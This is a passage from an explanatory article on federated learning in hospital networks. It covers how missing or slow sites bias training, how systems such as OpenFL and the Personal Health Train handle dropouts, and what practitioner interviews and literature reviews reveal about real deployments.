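| Prague | 2,424 | 74.0% | 57.5% |

Prague is left out of a third of the rounds and has at least 76% of the weight in the rest. Random selection therefore does not guarantee each hospital the influence its data warrant. The result also depends on how the server weights the selected hospitals.

The server's validation error covered only the two hospitals in each round, so it changed depending on which two took part. It was lowest when Brussels was missing, because the model made larger errors on Brussels scans. Stricker and colleagues found the same bias in their simulations of failed clients. If the final model came from the round with the lowest error, as the paper's description suggests, the choice favoured rounds without Brussels.

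On test scans, the model's average error was 10.7 points in Brussels, 9.7 in Greifswald and 9.0 in Prague. Denissen and colleagues suspect that the model did worst in Brussels because Brussels had so little data and because scanners and patients differed between centres. The paper does not include a run with all three hospitals in every round, which would have shown how much the planned absences contributed.

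### What happens when a hospital disappears

Hospitals in these systems usually initiate contact with the server. In *OpenFL*, Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022) describe the open-source software behind the FeTS network, in which each hospital's computer requests its next task from the server. Hospitals in the Personal Health Train also fetch their own instructions. This suits hospital firewalls but makes an outage harder to recognise, because the server receives no requests from a computer that has crashed or from one that is busy training.

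In FLightcase, a computer sends its model as one file, followed by a second, small file that marks the transfer as complete. If the connection breaks during the transfer, the second file does not arrive, so the receiver does not use the incomplete model. The paper's main text gives no time limit after which the server would continue without that model.

The Personal Health Train saves the latest successful model so that hospitals can resume from it. This protects only completed rounds, although Choudhury and colleagues describe it as tolerance to dropouts. The next round still needs every hospital, so if one leaves permanently, someone presumably has to stop the task and start a new one without it.

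The system's "secure aggregation server" also differs from the cryptographic protocol of the same name because it receives each hospital's weights in readable form and relies on access controls to keep people from seeing them. A missing hospital therefore leaves no masks that could spoil the sum, and the server could apply a robust rule to the individual updates. However, the hospitals have to trust whoever runs the server.

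To continue without a missing hospital, a server needs a deadline and a minimum number of results. In the example of 12 hospitals that are each online for 99% of rounds, a minimum of ten would let 99.98% of rounds finish on time instead of 89%. However, training would also continue if the same two hospitals missed every deadline. Pausing training after a hospital misses a set number of rounds in a row would prevent this.

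Hospitals should agree on such rules before training starts. OpenFL already requires all parties to approve in advance a plan that sets the number of rounds and the tasks the server may assign. But Google's system for phones sends devices their plan while the system is running.

Software can also fail before the first round. When Denissen and colleagues began in early 2023, they had trouble running OpenFL and Flower, another open-source system, on their network, so they wrote FLightcase. Local security settings then blocked their planned remote-access program, and they switched to one that works only through typed commands. All four of their computers ran the same operating system, which removed one common source of faults.

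### Timings from a network of 71 institutions

Some of the FeTS test sites belonged to a larger federation that had already trained a model together. According to Denissen and colleagues, Pati and colleagues reported in 2022 that 71 institutions had jointly improved a publicly available model for outlining glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The Dice score on validation scans rose by about 25%.

This federation recorded how long its members took, and the organisers of the FeTS challenge used some of these times for a second competition, on training methods. Teams trained models on 1,251 cases from real hospitals, but on a single computer that simulated the network. The simulated time for hospital $k$ to complete a round was

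$$T_k = T_{\text{down},k} + T_{\text{up},k} + T_{\text{val},k}\,N_{\text{val},k} + T_{\text{train},k}\,N_{\text{train},k}$$

The first two terms are the times for downloading and uploading the model. The others are the time per scan multiplied by the number of scans, for validation and for training. The organisers drew each of these times from a bell curve based on the measurements, and a round lasted until its slowest hospital finished. The formula doesn't account for hospitals that drop out, since even the slowest eventually returns a result. Foley and colleagues mention that teams in the first competition, in 2021, could also choose to account for network outages.

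The slowest hospitals in the FeTS simulation were those with the most scans, and sending the model took hardly any time compared with training. In the Personal Health Train, training took about equally long everywhere, and differences in speed came from the internet connection. The systems probably differed because the Personal Health Train used a fixed 10,000 training steps per round, whereas the FeTS simulation made training time proportional to the number of scans. A federation can therefore influence which hospitals become stragglers by how it divides the work.

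Five of the seven teams saved time by leaving some hospitals out of some or all rounds:

| Hospitals that trained in each round | Ranking score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The six largest | 2.75 |
| Alternately all hospitals and only the faster ones | 3.05 |
| All | 3.35 |
| Six at random | 3.67 |
| All except some large ones, dropped at random | 4.65 |
| Four at random | 4.69 |
| All | 5.85 |

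Zenk and colleagues report that every team that left hospitals out found that doing so sped up training without reducing accuracy. The ranking is weaker evidence, because the teams also combined the hospitals' weights in different ways. It also adds up results over all test patients, so it does not show whether results were worse for patients at the excluded hospitals.

Alternating between training rounds with all hospitals and rounds with only the faster ones uses everyone's data, but slow hospitals still lose influence. In the example where the best values for hospitals A and B are 0 and 10, the model settles at about 2.5 instead of 5 if B takes part only in every second round and the server does not correct for this.

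### What practitioners worry about

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work with federations of institutions. They compared the problems these people raised with those in the 200 most-cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrated on technical problems, such as communication overhead and differences between clients' data, while the interviewees were more concerned about organisational ones, such as a lack of awareness of federated learning and the need for someone to coordinate a project.

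The 12 problems in the comparison did not include dropout or lateness. Institutions may rarely drop out, but the study was not designed to test this. The interviewers' guiding questions covered whether clients trained synchronously, but not how often a client dropped out. Outages may also have come up within a broader category, such as setting up infrastructure.

The choice of interviewees also limits the findings. Nine of the 21 worked on healthcare, and only two of those nine belonged to organisations that contributed their own data. The others worked for software platforms or research groups. The study may therefore include little input from hospital IT staff, who would know most about outages.

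Several answers suggest that a hospital outage could last a long time. Developers usually have only restricted access to a client's computers, which makes faults hard to diagnose. One platform developer said that some hospital IT departments refused to grant administrator access, so researchers would probably have to visit in person. The FeTS organisers' long exchanges of log files and emails are consistent with this.

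Every deployment the interviewees described relied on one trusted coordinator, usually a leading member of the federation. Kuo and colleagues warn that this coordinator could become a single point of failure. The proofs about missing clients do not cover this case, because they assume that the server keeps working.

All the projects also operated under legal contracts covering matters such as the training procedure, expectations about data, and penalties. Some proofs require a maximum length for outages. A contract could set one, but Kuo and colleagues do not mention any that did.

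The interviewees' problems with data were often more basic than those in the research literature. Organisations stored files in different formats or used different names for the same information. An oncologist described a subtler difference in CT scans, where technicians at different hospitals wait different lengths of time between injections of contrast dye. This could affect every scan from a hospital without anyone there having made a mistake. Very few interviewees explicitly worried that differences in data would make the model worse, though Kuo and colleagues note that this effect is hard to measure outside simulations.

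According to the interviews, federations tend to form between organisations of similar size, partly because members with little data would otherwise benefit most. The research networks described earlier do not follow this pattern. Prague had 25 times as many scans as Brussels, and the largest site in the multiple sclerosis study had almost nine times as many cases as the smallest.

Some researchers wanted a guarantee that a client could leave and have its contribution removed. This is simple if the clients train separately and the server averages their models only once. In the first example of three hospitals, A had half of the data and sent a value of 0.80, and the average was 0.55. Subtracting A's share of 0.40 leaves 0.15, and dividing by the remaining half of the weight gives 0.30, the average without A. Subtraction no longer works after several rounds, because B and C have trained from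 models that A influenced.

### Hospitals and phone fleets

None of these medical networks trained on patients' own devices. The closest example in a 2026 review of heart-disease studies was a method intended for connected devices, but it used hospital records from Boston Medical Center, divided among five clients. Karthik and colleagues recorded signals from a real emergency button, but they also trained only simulated clients.

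According to Kuo and colleagues, technology companies run the best-known cross-device systems and have sole access to the devices. One company can therefore set the rules for the whole fleet, whereas a hospital federation has to negotiate changes with each member. Some devices in a medical fleet could still be hard to replace. There might be enough home heart monitors to tolerate random dropouts, but only a few of the patients might have a particular rare condition.

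### How many studies used a live network

The heart-disease review, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers 22 studies published between 2022 and 2025.

| Feature | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Data from real, separate sites | 9 |
| Partly distributed data or approximated sites | 5 |
| Mainly simulated clients | 8 |
| Test at a site or on a dataset not used for training | 6 |
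| Test on patients from a later period | 1 |
| Clear figures on communication or computing | 3 |
| Formal comparison of patient subgroups | 0 |
| Complete plan for monitoring or updating the model in use | 0 |

Researchers can use data from separate sites without a live network by dividing an existing multi-hospital registry by hospital and running every client on one computer. One of the 22 studies used a registry of 16 Dutch hospitals, and another divided a single clinical trial into 16 regions. Hospitals may therefore have trained a model together in fewer than nine of the studies.

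Li and colleagues judged 18 of the 22 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in the analysis, such as too little testing on outside data. Their signs of readiness for clinical use include communication overhead and monitoring, but not the handling of missing or late clients. In one study, Khan and colleagues let clients send updates asynchronously. Accuracy on one dataset was 89.9%, compared with 86.3% when the server waited for every client, but the clients were simulated.

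In the Dutch registry study, the federated model ranked patients by risk almost as well as a centrally trained one, with areas under the curve of 0.67 and 0.68. However, the accuracy of its predicted probabilities varied between hospitals that had not taken part in training. A doctor at one of these hospitals could therefore overestimate or underestimate a patient's risk, even though the model's overall performance looked sound.

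*Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a review of 68 studies, found that only six of them (9%) trained a model across institutions. The two reviews' figures are not directly comparable, because the cancer review does not count simulations with data from real sites as training across institutions.

### Failures that leave no record

The cancer and heart-disease reviews are unlikely to include federations that collapsed before producing results. The cancer review searched 6,361 records but accepted only peer-reviewed papers that described a method and included an experimental evaluation or a working system. The heart-disease review also required papers to give enough detail about their methods and evaluation. The interviews did include a failed project, in finance, which a researcher blamed on the partner company's lack of interest.

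The researchers who reported on working networks also had a reason to emphasise success. All three training networks used systems that the researchers had built or extended, and they wrote the papers to show that these systems worked. The papers cover obstacles to setting up a network in some detail but include much less about interruptions during training.

Even a complete record from a small network would leave much uncertainty about how often sites fail. If Hindawi and colleagues had logged all 50 rounds at their three sites and found no outages in those 150 observations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% at the 95% confidence level, assuming failures are independent. At that rate, a network of 12 hospitals would have at least one outage in about 22% of rounds. Real outages often last for several rounds, so 150 observations would leave more uncertainty than this calculation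 suggests.

Better records would take little effort to keep. In the Personal Health Train, researchers can already see whether each round was completed or aborted. A log with one line per hospital per round would have had 604 lines for both groups together, and each line could give the start and end times and the reason for any absence. The reason matters because a hospital installing an update will soon be back, while one that has lost its ethics approval may not return.

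Networks could also measure the harm caused by a hospital's absence by leaving out each hospital in turn, as suggested earlier for simulations. This requires neither separate local models nor pooled data. Hindawi and colleagues compared the federated model with a locally trained one at only one site, because training local models requires technical expertise that may not be available everywhere, and privacy rules prevented them from pooling the data for a central comparison. Excluding transfer times, 26 rounds would take about 18 hours for the group of seven hospitals in the Personal Health Train, so the seven runs would take a little over five days.
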